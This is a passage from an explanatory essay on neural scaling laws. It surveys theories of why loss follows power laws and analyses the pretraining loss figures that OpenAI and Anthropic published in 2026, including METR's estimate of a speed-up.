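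The other two cases are resolution-limited, because the network describes the surface in finer and finer detail. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers them more relevant to language models, since developers have kept increasing both parameters and text. A cap on text would make the variance-limited cases matter more. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), both types of scaling are always present in linear models, with an exponent for the scarcest resource that depends on the data and model, and an exponent of 1 for the others.

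Bahri and colleagues also found that merging the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it considerably. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the structure of the images than on how they are categorized. However, the relation between exponent and dimension was much less clear on standard image datasets than on artificial ones.

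### More features than dimensions

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. In the models that *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) considers, the width is at most a few thousand, but the vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, and there are many more concepts to represent. The model therefore has to represent tokens and concepts as directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. When one of these features is active, it slightly disturbs the model's reading of the others.

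Liu and colleagues studied this with a small network trained to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct the list. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero.

With weak superposition, the network stores roughly the m most common features and leaves out the rest. Its loss is the total frequency of the features it leaves out, as in the quantization model, so the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

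With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and its loss comes from interference. If many directions spread out as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. The loss should therefore fall as 1/m, so doubling the width m should halve it. Liu and colleagues tried feature frequencies that fell as a power law, exponentially, and linearly. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m in all three cases.

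This result has an exception when the k-th feature's frequency is proportional to k^(−(1+α)) with α above 0.5. The exponent then rises from 1 to about 2α. Token frequencies fall roughly as 1/k, so their α is about 0, well below 0.5.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token, the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88. The number of parameters in the Chinchilla models grew roughly as width to the power 2.5, so an exact 1/m law would give a parameter exponent of 0.40, slightly above the 0.35 that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted.

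These tests show that superposition is present and that the loss falls at about the predicted rate, but not that superposition causes that rate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that measuring the output layer does not establish what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and the small network has no layers that process text.

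If superposition explains the curve, making a model wider should keep improving it but become an inefficient way to do so. Liu and colleagues think this kind of scaling is already reaching its limits for that reason, and suggest training methods that encourage superposition so smaller models can match larger ones.

### Why confident predictions take so long to learn

The superposition explanation concerns model size, and *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar one for training time. It relies on softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model has to raise that token's score far above the others, but each training step makes a smaller correction as the scores spread out.

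Let β be the typical spread of the scores. When the correct predictions are highly confident, most of the remaining loss comes from cases where two scores are nearly tied, and these become rarer in proportion to 1/β. The loss therefore falls as 1/β, and the force pushing β upwards is the slope of that curve, which falls as 1/β². If β grows at a rate proportional to 1/β², then β³ grows in proportion to training time t, so:

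loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

Liu and colleagues found that the excess loss of a one-layer network followed a power law with an exponent of one-third when the correct probabilities were concentrated on a few options. Eight times as much training then halved the excess loss, whatever the frequencies in the data. When the probabilities were nearly equal, the loss fell much faster and did not follow a power law. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent when the softmax is inside the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences a prediction.

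Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these results with a third, that error falls as 1/depth because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. If width and depth grow together, excess loss then falls as N^(−1/3), and when every training step uses new text, the data exponent is also 1/3. Equal exponents imply that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The implied compute exponent is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is between the 0.15 from the published Chinchilla fit and the 0.18 from the corrected one.

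Liu and Gore fitted the time exponent as a free parameter for four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence on width and depth is weaker, because the Pythia models cover a narrow range of sizes. In Farseer, another model family they used, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so the data cannot separate their effects.

Liu and Gore argue that pretraining is limited by the number of training steps. On their account, if text runs short, developers may still be able to lower the loss by reusing a dataset that is large and varied enough. The one-third law should end when the model's predictions become nearly as confident as the correct ones, but the loss would then fall faster.

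### Random walks without a power law

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether scaling laws can arise without a power law in the data. They placed about 53,000 connections at random among 8,192 points, giving each point about 13 neighbours on average. To generate a sequence, they started at one point and repeatedly moved to a randomly chosen neighbour. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point.

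The best prediction gives equal probability to every neighbour of the current point, and knowing earlier steps does not improve it. All points occur about equally often, and the statistical link between two steps weakens exponentially with the distance between them, so neither the frequencies nor the links follow a power law.

The loss still followed a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The squared error of the power-law fit was about 1/7 that of the best exponential fit for the parameter curves, and about 1/24 for the data curves. The manifold account does not seem to explain the result either, because the sequences are separate points with no obvious smooth surface.

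Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real language in stages. They first used text generated from the frequencies of word pairs, then text generated by small transformers trained on web text, and finally the web text itself. The table gives the average exponents for two-layer models with the same training setup.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
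| Text generated from token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Educational web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Supporters of the data view can cite this table, because its exponents change substantially with the data. A power law may be possible without heavy tails, but something about natural language makes its curve much shallower than the one for random walks.

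They can also reply that random walks are an easy case. Estimating a fixed table of probabilities by counting gives an error that falls as 1/D, and *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* calls an exponent of 1 "trivial scaling". Hutter also introduced heavy tails to explain exponents smaller than the usual ones. But this reply is incomplete, because the data exponent was 0.75 instead of 1, and counting does not explain why the loss also follows a power law in parameters.

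Power laws might also develop inside the neural network even if the data have none. Barkeshli and colleagues raise this possibility but did not examine the networks' internal activity. They trained on walks through a graph, and the power-law fits improved when they gave the graph's connections unequal weights. This suggests that the structure of the data can bring the scaling curve closer to a power law. But the weighted walks still had no power law, and a graph whose number of connections per point did follow one gave a slightly worse fit for parameters.

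More generally, the measured slopes may not be stable. They changed with the range of points included in the fit, and the random-walk results depended on careful tuning. Barkeshli and colleagues note that perfect tuning at every size might remove the power law in parameters, because small models often fail to learn something they have room to store. In that case, the curve would partly reflect the weakness of the training method.

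The random graph also contains a finite number of connections. A large enough model could store them all, after which more parameters would not help. The experiment therefore shows that a power law can appear over the range that researchers measure even when there is a finite amount to learn.

### One dataset with two regimes

Brill's model connects the manifold account with the quantization model. In it, neighbouring pieces of data that require the same behaviour join into clusters. The model uses percolation theory, the study of how random connections form larger structures. With few connections, the clusters stay separate and act as quanta. Once the share of connections passes a threshold, one giant cluster forms and dominates the data. The network then has a single surface to approximate, as Sharma and Kaplan assumed.

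Brill suggests that real datasets are near the threshold because people choose problems that a model can learn. Far below the threshold, almost nothing learned from one example would apply to another. Far above it, the data would form one surface with so many dimensions that progress would be extremely slow.

At the threshold, clusters in high-dimensional data have an effective dimension of 4. A network that fits straight pieces therefore reduces its error within each cluster with an exponent of 4/4, or 1, the same exponent as for learning new clusters. This puts it on the border between the two kinds of scaling, and a slightly better or worse network could fall on either side.

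The model predicts a data exponent of 0.5 at the threshold, above the 0.28 and 0.37 fitted to Chinchilla. If the model is right, developers could still achieve a steeper curve. For parameters, it predicts an exponent of 0.39, close to the measured 0.35, if usable capacity grows with width, and an exponent of 1 if capacity grows with the number of parameters. Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters, using a method that predicts from the nearest known example, and the results matched the theory. Nobody has yet shown that text forms such clusters.

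### Which accounts can be true together

The manifold account is compatible with heavy tails. Bahri and colleagues show that smooth functions on a surface of dimension d typically have a power-law spectrum, so the manifold and spectral derivations can describe the same data in different ways. In both, the exponent comes from the data, although the relevant surface or spectrum also depends on the network.

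The superposition and softmax explanations are compatible, because one concerns width and the other training time. Both allow the data to be heavy-tailed. But in both, the model determines the exponent and the data determines mainly the height of the curve, which contradicts the quantization model's claim that the data determines the exponent.

The total loss could still be a sum of terms from several sources. If rare knowledge contributes a term with an exponent below 1/3, that term should dominate at large scales and make the curve shallower. Liu and Gore propose the opposite order, in which the data determine the exponent early in training and the exponent later rises to about 1/3 as predictions become more confident. The early exponent would be close to the 0.14 to 0.19 they cite from *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*.

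Existing experiments do not settle the disagreement. Training on Pan and colleagues' invented biographies produced a smooth power law only when some people appeared more often than others, but training on random walks produced one even when frequencies were nearly equal. This may be because a model can gradually improve its estimates for all the points on a graph, whereas it either remembers a person's birthday or doesn't. If so, only some kinds of learning need a heavy tail to produce a smooth power law, and the question for language is whether those kinds account for most of the loss.

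Training choices also appear to affect the slope on natural text. Barkeshli and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.35 with a standard training setup and 0.50 with one that adjusts the learning rate and initial parameters to the model's width. The two sets of runs also differed in batch size and context length, so the comparison is preliminary. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls the structure of the data a leading explanation for scaling laws but warns that the exponents can also depend on how a network learns and how researchers prepare the data.

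If the model sets the exponent, a better architecture or training method could speed up progress at every later scale. The strongest form of the data view rules this out. We could also infer less from the curve about how much remains to be learned, because its slope would reflect the model's limitations. A direct test would be to train the same models on natural texts with different tails and check whether the slope changes or only the height.

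## Whether the tail of things to learn has an end

If the data determines the scaling curve, the curve can continue only as long as models keep finding rarer things to learn. Word counts have a heavy tail, but we can't tell from them why it exists or how far it goes. If we knew what causes heavy tails, we might have some reason to expect one in knowledge too, and to expect it to continue beyond what anyone has measured.

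### Mixtures of many sources

Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, trace Zipf's law to mixtures. They describe each observation by its surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability, which is also how the loss scores a token. Under Zipf's law, rare words together make up a large share of a text, so its words cover a wide range of surprise. Aitchison and colleagues show that, conversely, observations that cover a wide enough range of surprise approximately follow Zipf's law, even when they cover it unevenly.

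A single simple source rarely has such a range. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives about 900 heads in nearly every run of 1,000 flips, so the surprise of a run is nearly always around 325. But a mixture of many simple sources, each centred on a different level of surprise, can cover a wide range.

Parts of speech work this way. English has a few very common conjunctions and a huge number of mostly rare nouns. No single part of speech in the data followed Zipf's law, except possibly verbs, but all the words together did. Aitchison and colleagues found that the part of speech accounts for 58% of the variation in surprise, so much of the variation has some other source. They can only speculate about why the classes differ in frequency. One possible reason is that "and" fits into a sentence about anything, while "ream" fits into very few.

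Training text mixes textbooks, news, fiction, code and conversation, so on this account a large and varied collection should have a heavy tail even if no one designs it to.

### Data that looks rich but is soon exhausted

Data can vary widely in surprise and still contain little to learn. A dataset could mix runs of 1,000 flips from many coins, some fair and some that almost always land heads. The surprise of a run would range from about 693 nats for a fair coin to nearly zero for the most biased ones, and the runs would look roughly Zipfian. Yet, as with the single biased coin earlier, the only thing to learn about each coin is its bias.

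After n flips of one coin, the remaining error in the estimated bias adds about 1/(2n) nats to the loss on the next flip. Over a million flips, these additions total about 7 nats, or 10 bits.

Machine-made training data can run out in the same way. A short program can produce billions of different-looking puzzles, but a model that has worked out the program has nothing left to learn from them.

### Hierarchies and a very large world

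Hierarchies could provide something new to learn at every level of detail. Animals, for example, divide into broad groups, the groups into families, and the families into species. Finer distinctions matter less often, but there are more of them.

Suppose every category splits into ten, and the total value of each level of detail is a fixed fraction r of the value of the level above it. Moving down one level then multiplies the number of things learned by ten and the remaining value by r. The remaining value therefore falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of things learned and 10^(−α) = r. An r of 0.32 gives α = 0.5, and the parameter exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues corresponds to an r of about 0.46.

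If r were 0.01, almost all of a model's gains would come from the coarsest distinctions. If r were above 1, most of the information would lie in details too fine for any model to learn, and the data would look like noise. A steady power law requires r to stay roughly constant over many levels, and nobody has measured whether it does for text. Hierarchy alone is not enough to produce a power law, since the experiments with nested rules described earlier produced a single S-shaped drop. Brill's clusters could also produce a heavy tail.

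Any real hierarchy must end somewhere. Supporters of the data view reply that a finite world can be treated as endless when the model is much smaller than the world, just as engineers treat water as a continuous fluid although it is made of a finite number of molecules. If the world contains far more detail than a model can store, there will always be something rarer left for the model to learn.

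This is a reasonable argument about the world, but models learn from what people have written, which is finite and much smaller. The argument also includes no estimate of the tail's length, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the tail will last through another tenfold increase in scale or a millionfold one.

### Hilberg's hypothesis

Hilberg's hypothesis turns the question of an endless tail into something that researchers can measure. In 1990, the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined Claude Shannon's experiments from the early 1950s on how well people predict English text. He proposed that the total information in a text of length t grows as:

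information ≈ h × t + c × t^θ

Here h is the floor, the unpredictability per token that no amount of context removes. The second term, with θ between 0 and 1, is information that a reader learns once and can then reuse, such as names, facts and vocabulary. It adds an average of c × t^(−(1−θ)) per token, which shrinks as the text gets longer.

The reusable information grows only as the logarithm of t for a coin, and for a fixed list of facts it stops growing once the text has mentioned them all. Hilberg's hypothesis therefore amounts to claiming that language never runs out of things to learn.

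Hilberg guessed that θ was 0.5 from data on contexts of at most 100 characters. Later researchers ran a text-compression program on much larger collections of text and found that θ was about 0.8, with little difference between languages or writing systems. The value depends on the compression method, and a finite collection can't show that the growth continues forever.

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, connects this growth to scaling laws. His main example is the Santa Fe process, an artificial text made of statements such as "fact 17 is true". A random draw chooses the number of the fact, and a fixed list of coin flips determines whether that fact is true, so the text never contradicts itself. The argument has four steps:

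1. **Zipf's law:** the k-th most common fact appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−1/θ).
2. **Heaps' law, which describes how vocabulary grows with the length of a text:** as with Hutter's memorising learner, t statements cover most facts with a frequency above 1/t, so the number of different facts is proportional to t^θ.
3. **Hilberg's law:** the first mention of each fact supplies one new bit, and later mentions only repeat it. The reusable information also grows as t^θ.
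4. **Neural scaling:** a model trained on t statements meets new facts at a rate proportional to t^(−(1−θ)). Its excess loss therefore cannot fall faster than this. If the model can store only n bits, its excess loss cannot fall faster than n^(−(1−θ)/θ).

When θ = 0.8, ten times as much text mentions about 6.3 times as many facts, and at least 63% of the excess loss remains.

These are the exponents of the quantization model, with α = 1/θ − 1. Dębowski generalizes the last step to any architecture and to any source of text whose reusable information grows quickly enough, even if the text does not consist of separate facts. The third step still depends on the structure of the Santa Fe process.

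The theorem limits how fast the loss can fall but does not show that a model can reach that limit. For θ = 0.8, the largest possible exponents are 0.20 for text and 0.25 for parameters. Dębowski compares these with the exponents Kaplan and colleagues measured, 0.095 and 0.076, which are well below the limits. But the theorem is about excess loss, and the excess-loss exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.28 and 0.34, exceed both limits.

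One possible explanation is that 0.8 is too high because the compression program misses patterns that a language model finds. A data exponent of 0.28 requires a θ of at most 0.72, and the corrected exponent of 0.37 requires at most 0.63. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, which Dębowski notes also starts from Hilberg's law, gives some support for a value below 0.8. Its measurements of how context reduces uncertainty imply a θ of about 0.73 for WikiText and 0.68 for TinyStories.

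Dębowski acknowledges other weak points in his argument. The frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k, which should make vocabulary grow in proportion to the length of a text, but in novel-sized texts it grows as about the 0.8 power of length. His treatment of compute also rests on a questionable assumption. For the data view, the most important uncertainty is whether the reusable information is knowledge about the world or the arbitrary forms of words, which readers have to memorise. Even if Hilberg's law were confirmed, we would not know which of these has the endless tail.

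### What running out would look like

If there are only K quanta, a model that has learned the first n is missing the other K − n, so its excess loss is proportional to n^(−α) − K^(−α). The table compares an endless tail with one that stops at a million quanta, both with α = 0.5.

| Quanta learned | Excess loss, endless tail | Excess loss, tail of 1,000,000 | Left after the last tenfold step, endless tail | Left after the last tenfold step, tail of 1,000,000 |
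|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0316 | 0.0306 | 32% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 | 32% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0022 | 32% | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0 | 32% | 0% |

As the model nears the end of the tail, the excess loss falls faster than the power law. On logarithmic axes, the slope has doubled by the time the model has learned a quarter of the quanta, and the curve then drops steeply towards zero. If the curve instead flattens, the likely causes are a bottleneck in training or a wrong value for the floor, rather than an exhausted tail.

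Unfortunately, the steepening gives no advance warning unless we know the floor from some other source. The total loss in this model is:

loss = floor + b × n^(−α) − b × K^(−α)

The last term is constant, so the total loss follows an ordinary power law whose apparent floor is too low by b × K^(−α). A developer who estimated the floor from the loss curve would get this lower value and an excellent fit. The loss would later stop falling abruptly at the true floor, above the fitted one.

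The gap between the apparent floor and the true one could be small. If the parameter term in the corrected Chinchilla formula came from a tail that ended at one trillion parameters, the apparent floor would be only about 0.03 too low, which is also the standard error of Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor.

The end would be less abrupt if the amount of training text were the limit. In the example with a million quanta, the rarest one appears about once in 2.6 billion examples, so when a model first saw each of the last few quanta would depend on chance.

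### How uncertain the floor is

The two Chinchilla fits have floors of 1.69 and 1.82 and give Chinchilla an excess loss of 0.25 and 0.16, respectively. The original team also reported far too little uncertainty about how to divide compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a precise estimate would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

An error of this size in the floor can create a convincing bend. The next table shows the losses from the corrected formula minus each of the two floors.

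| Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Excess above 1.82 | Excess above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 0.157 | 0.284 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.89 | 0.069 | 0.196 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.85 | 0.030 | 0.158 |

With the correct floor, each step leaves 44% of the excess loss. With the lower floor, the first step leaves 69% and the second 80%, so scaling seems to be slowing down even though the losses follow the formula exactly. Subtracting too high a floor makes the tail seem to run out. If the published constants were right and someone subtracted 1.82, the second model's excess loss would already be slightly below zero.

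The choice of formula can affect the estimated floor even more. *Skaling* raises the sum of Chinchilla's parameter and data terms to a power k before adding the floor. This lowers the estimated floor from 1.75 to 1.14 for one set of training runs and from 0.45 to 0.03 for another. When k is below 1, the removable part of the loss shrinks more slowly, so the formula can fit a flattening curve without a high floor.

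None of the team's runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the team cannot tell a slowly shrinking term from a constant. It therefore does not conclude that the second floor is really close to zero. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas performed about equally well.

Even with the formula fixed, many sets of constants can fit the same runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to four real sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute they predicted a given loss would require.

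Part of this spread arose because the usual fitting method stopped before reaching the best fit. But better fitting may not remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best possible score that differed by a factor of about 75. A forecast from one fitted curve can therefore look much more certain than the data justify.

### Scaling laws with changes of slope

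A curve might also follow one power law for a while and then another. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed a formula for such curves from astrophysics, where "broken" means only that the slope changes. With one break, the formula is:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the scale, y the error and a the floor. When x is well below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀, which changes to c₀ + c₁ once x is well above d. The constant f determines how sharp that change is. Each extra bracket adds another break, and some constants make the error rise for a while before it falls again, which an ordinary power law cannot do.

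Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four simpler ones to small-scale results, then compared their predictions at larger scales. The broken law predicted best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. Its advantage mattered much less for pretraining loss, where it predicted best for three of five language models, but a single power law with a floor was already accurate to within about 0.2% for all five.

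With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit does not explain why the slope changes. A break could come from the data, for instance if the frequency of rare items falls faster beyond some point. It could equally come from the network or the way it learns.

The formula also cannot predict a sharp break from results well below it. When Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, its error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no random variation, they needed data up to almost exactly the point of the break. Smooth results so far therefore cannot rule out a sharp change at a larger scale.

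In *Science* in 2012, the applied mathematicians Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter criticised how readily researchers in many fields claim to find power laws. According to Johnston's *Pondering the power law*, they argued that many such findings have weak statistical support and reveal little about the underlying mechanism. Neural scaling laws do better than many of these examples because developers use them to predict the losses of new models, though their mechanism is still disputed.

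One rule of thumb is that a power law should form a straight line on a log-log plot across at least two powers of ten on both axes. With an exponent of 0.34, model size must grow by about six powers of ten for the parameter term of the loss to fall by two. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models whose sizes spanned just over two powers of ten. Over a range that short, a tail that slowly thins out can be very hard to distinguish from one that never ends.

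## What the labs' own loss figures show about the slowdown

From 2024 until late 2026, outsiders argued about a slowdown in pretraining without knowing the models' losses. Developers rarely publish these figures, because competitors can use them to judge how good a company's data and training methods are. OpenAI released its figures on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

Both companies did so as part of a debate about safety. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of data, much as Selsam had. He regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates. He proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better.

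### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. According to a Weights & Biases account of GPT-4.5's training, huge internet datasets often contain benchmark questions or close variants of them, so a good score may reflect memorization. Private code avoids most of that problem.

The company scored the base models, which are the networks after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

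| Model | Release | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.94, and the two sets of numbers have no common scale.

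After GPT-4, the loss barely fell for almost three years, with GPT-4.5 the one clear exception. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had only a slightly lower loss than GPT-4. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 Astra it was 0.15 below GPT-4's, nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

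METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the size of the change two days after OpenAI's post. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times, which is wide because there are so few models.

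The slower rate makes the early period look steadier than it was. Most of the fall in those years came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose losses differ by 0.08. At 0.022 a year, that fall would take more than three and a half years. In the roughly two years from GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only about 0.01. A line through the later models alone would probably be flatter, which would make the acceleration in 2026 greater.

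overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss kept falling at the 2026 rate from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. But METR's line covers less than a year of releases, and no theory of scaling predicts that loss falls linearly over time.

### Anthropic's losses since Claude 1

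Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law study, replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. He published Anthropic's curve alongside OpenAI's.

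| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

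The values look much lower than OpenAI's, but they don't show which company has the better models. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's caution that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves.

In the values 机器之心 lists for Anthropic, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell by about 0.031 a year, or 1.7 times as fast, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the strongest unreleased model, from November 2026. This change seems milder than the sharp downward turn in 2026 that the outlet describes. The outlet lists no model between February 2025 and April 2026, so much of the later fall could have happened in 2025.

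The unreleased models did improve quickly, by 0.013 in the three months to November. That is equivalent to 0.052 a year, though a rate based on three months could easily change with the next model.

OpenAI's flat period lasted from early 2023 to the end of 2025, while Anthropic's three equal values cover only eight months. A limit shared by all companies, such as a shortage of public text, should have affected both at about the same time. The different timing suggests that each company's own decisions mattered more.

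Release dates also don't show exactly when a lab made its progress. OpenAI had finished a first round of training on GPT-4.5 five months before its release. In August 2026, Anthropic already had an unreleased model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which it released later that year. If a company shortens the delay between training and release, its improvements will bunch together on the chart even if the research advanced at a steady pace.

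### Could the shape be an artefact?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but considers it possible. Several features of the test could distort the curve, though not all in the same direction.

One is a change of tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 possible tokens, and GPT-4o used o200k, which has about 200,000. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that models of identical capacity can have very different losses if their vocabularies differ in size. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same file divides into fewer of them. The total uncertainty about the file stays the same but is spread over fewer tokens, so the average loss per token rises.

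OpenAI may not have corrected for this change. If o200k divides the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96, on the new scale. The drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.006, so part of the plateau would disappear. The rest would remain, because o3 and GPT-5.2 were not notably better than GPT-4o. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token would avoid the problem.

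A new tokeniser could also have made the loss appear to fall in 2026, but the change would have to be large. To lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without any improvement in prediction, the tokeniser would have to divide the same code into 19% more tokens. A new tokeniser would also produce a single drop, whereas OpenAI's loss fell in stages. GPT-5.5's loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's, GPT-6.2 Astra's was much lower, and the unreleased model's was lower still.

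OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. This affects comparisons between models less than it affects each model's own loss, because every model predicts the same code and an unusually difficult file raises all their losses together. Suppose the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of about 0.5 across tokens, and the set is equivalent to 10,000 independent tokens. The standard error of the average difference is 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005. An error of that size could easily account for the gap between GPT-4o and o3, but the fall to GPT-6.2 Astra is nearly 30 times the standard error.

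The concern about testing on code is harder to dismiss. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on 546 kinds of English text and code, so that researchers would not have to assume that progress on one kind carries over to others. A developer that adds more code to its training mixture will lower its model's loss on code, even if the model becomes no better at predicting anything else. OpenAI's test could therefore exaggerate the gains of recent models if the company trained them more heavily on code. It could also understate the gains of GPT-4.5, whose weak coding Bloomberg's sources had partly blamed on a lack of code in its training data.

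Some evidence from open models, whose weights anyone can download, points the other way. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied how these models' abilities change over time when their base models have the same perplexity. His results hardly depended on whether he calculated perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data. If the same is true of OpenAI's models, code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general. However, Ivanov is unsure whether his findings transfer to the leading closed models.

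A fixed test set may also favour newer models simply because their training data is more recent. Programmers adopt new software libraries every year, and a model trained before a library existed will be bad at predicting code that uses it. If OpenAI's test code is recent, some of the older models' loss comes from their older training data.

Changes in training can also move the loss figure. Kaplan mentions how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of a run, and the addition of training goals besides next-token prediction. According to 机器之心, he argues that a developer under a loss limit could use such changes to make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product. The same changes could also shift a loss curve unintentionally. If OpenAI changed its training in this way between 2025 and 2026, some of the apparent acceleration would come from those changes. Larsen,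 Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise a similar concern about new tokenisers and about training goals such as predicting several tokens at once.

METR found that a broad index of ability did not speed up nearly as much as the loss fell, which gives some support to Ord's worry. METR has since suggested another explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis. How ability relates to loss is a separate question from whether the loss fell.

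The fall in 2026 is probably real. It is large compared with any plausible sampling error, it happened in several steps, and Anthropic's loss also reached new lows that year on different data. The exact speed-up is much less certain. Anthropic's change was milder, so METR's factor of seven probably describes only OpenAI's releases on one test, not how much faster pretraining improved across the industry.

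### Why the loss stood still

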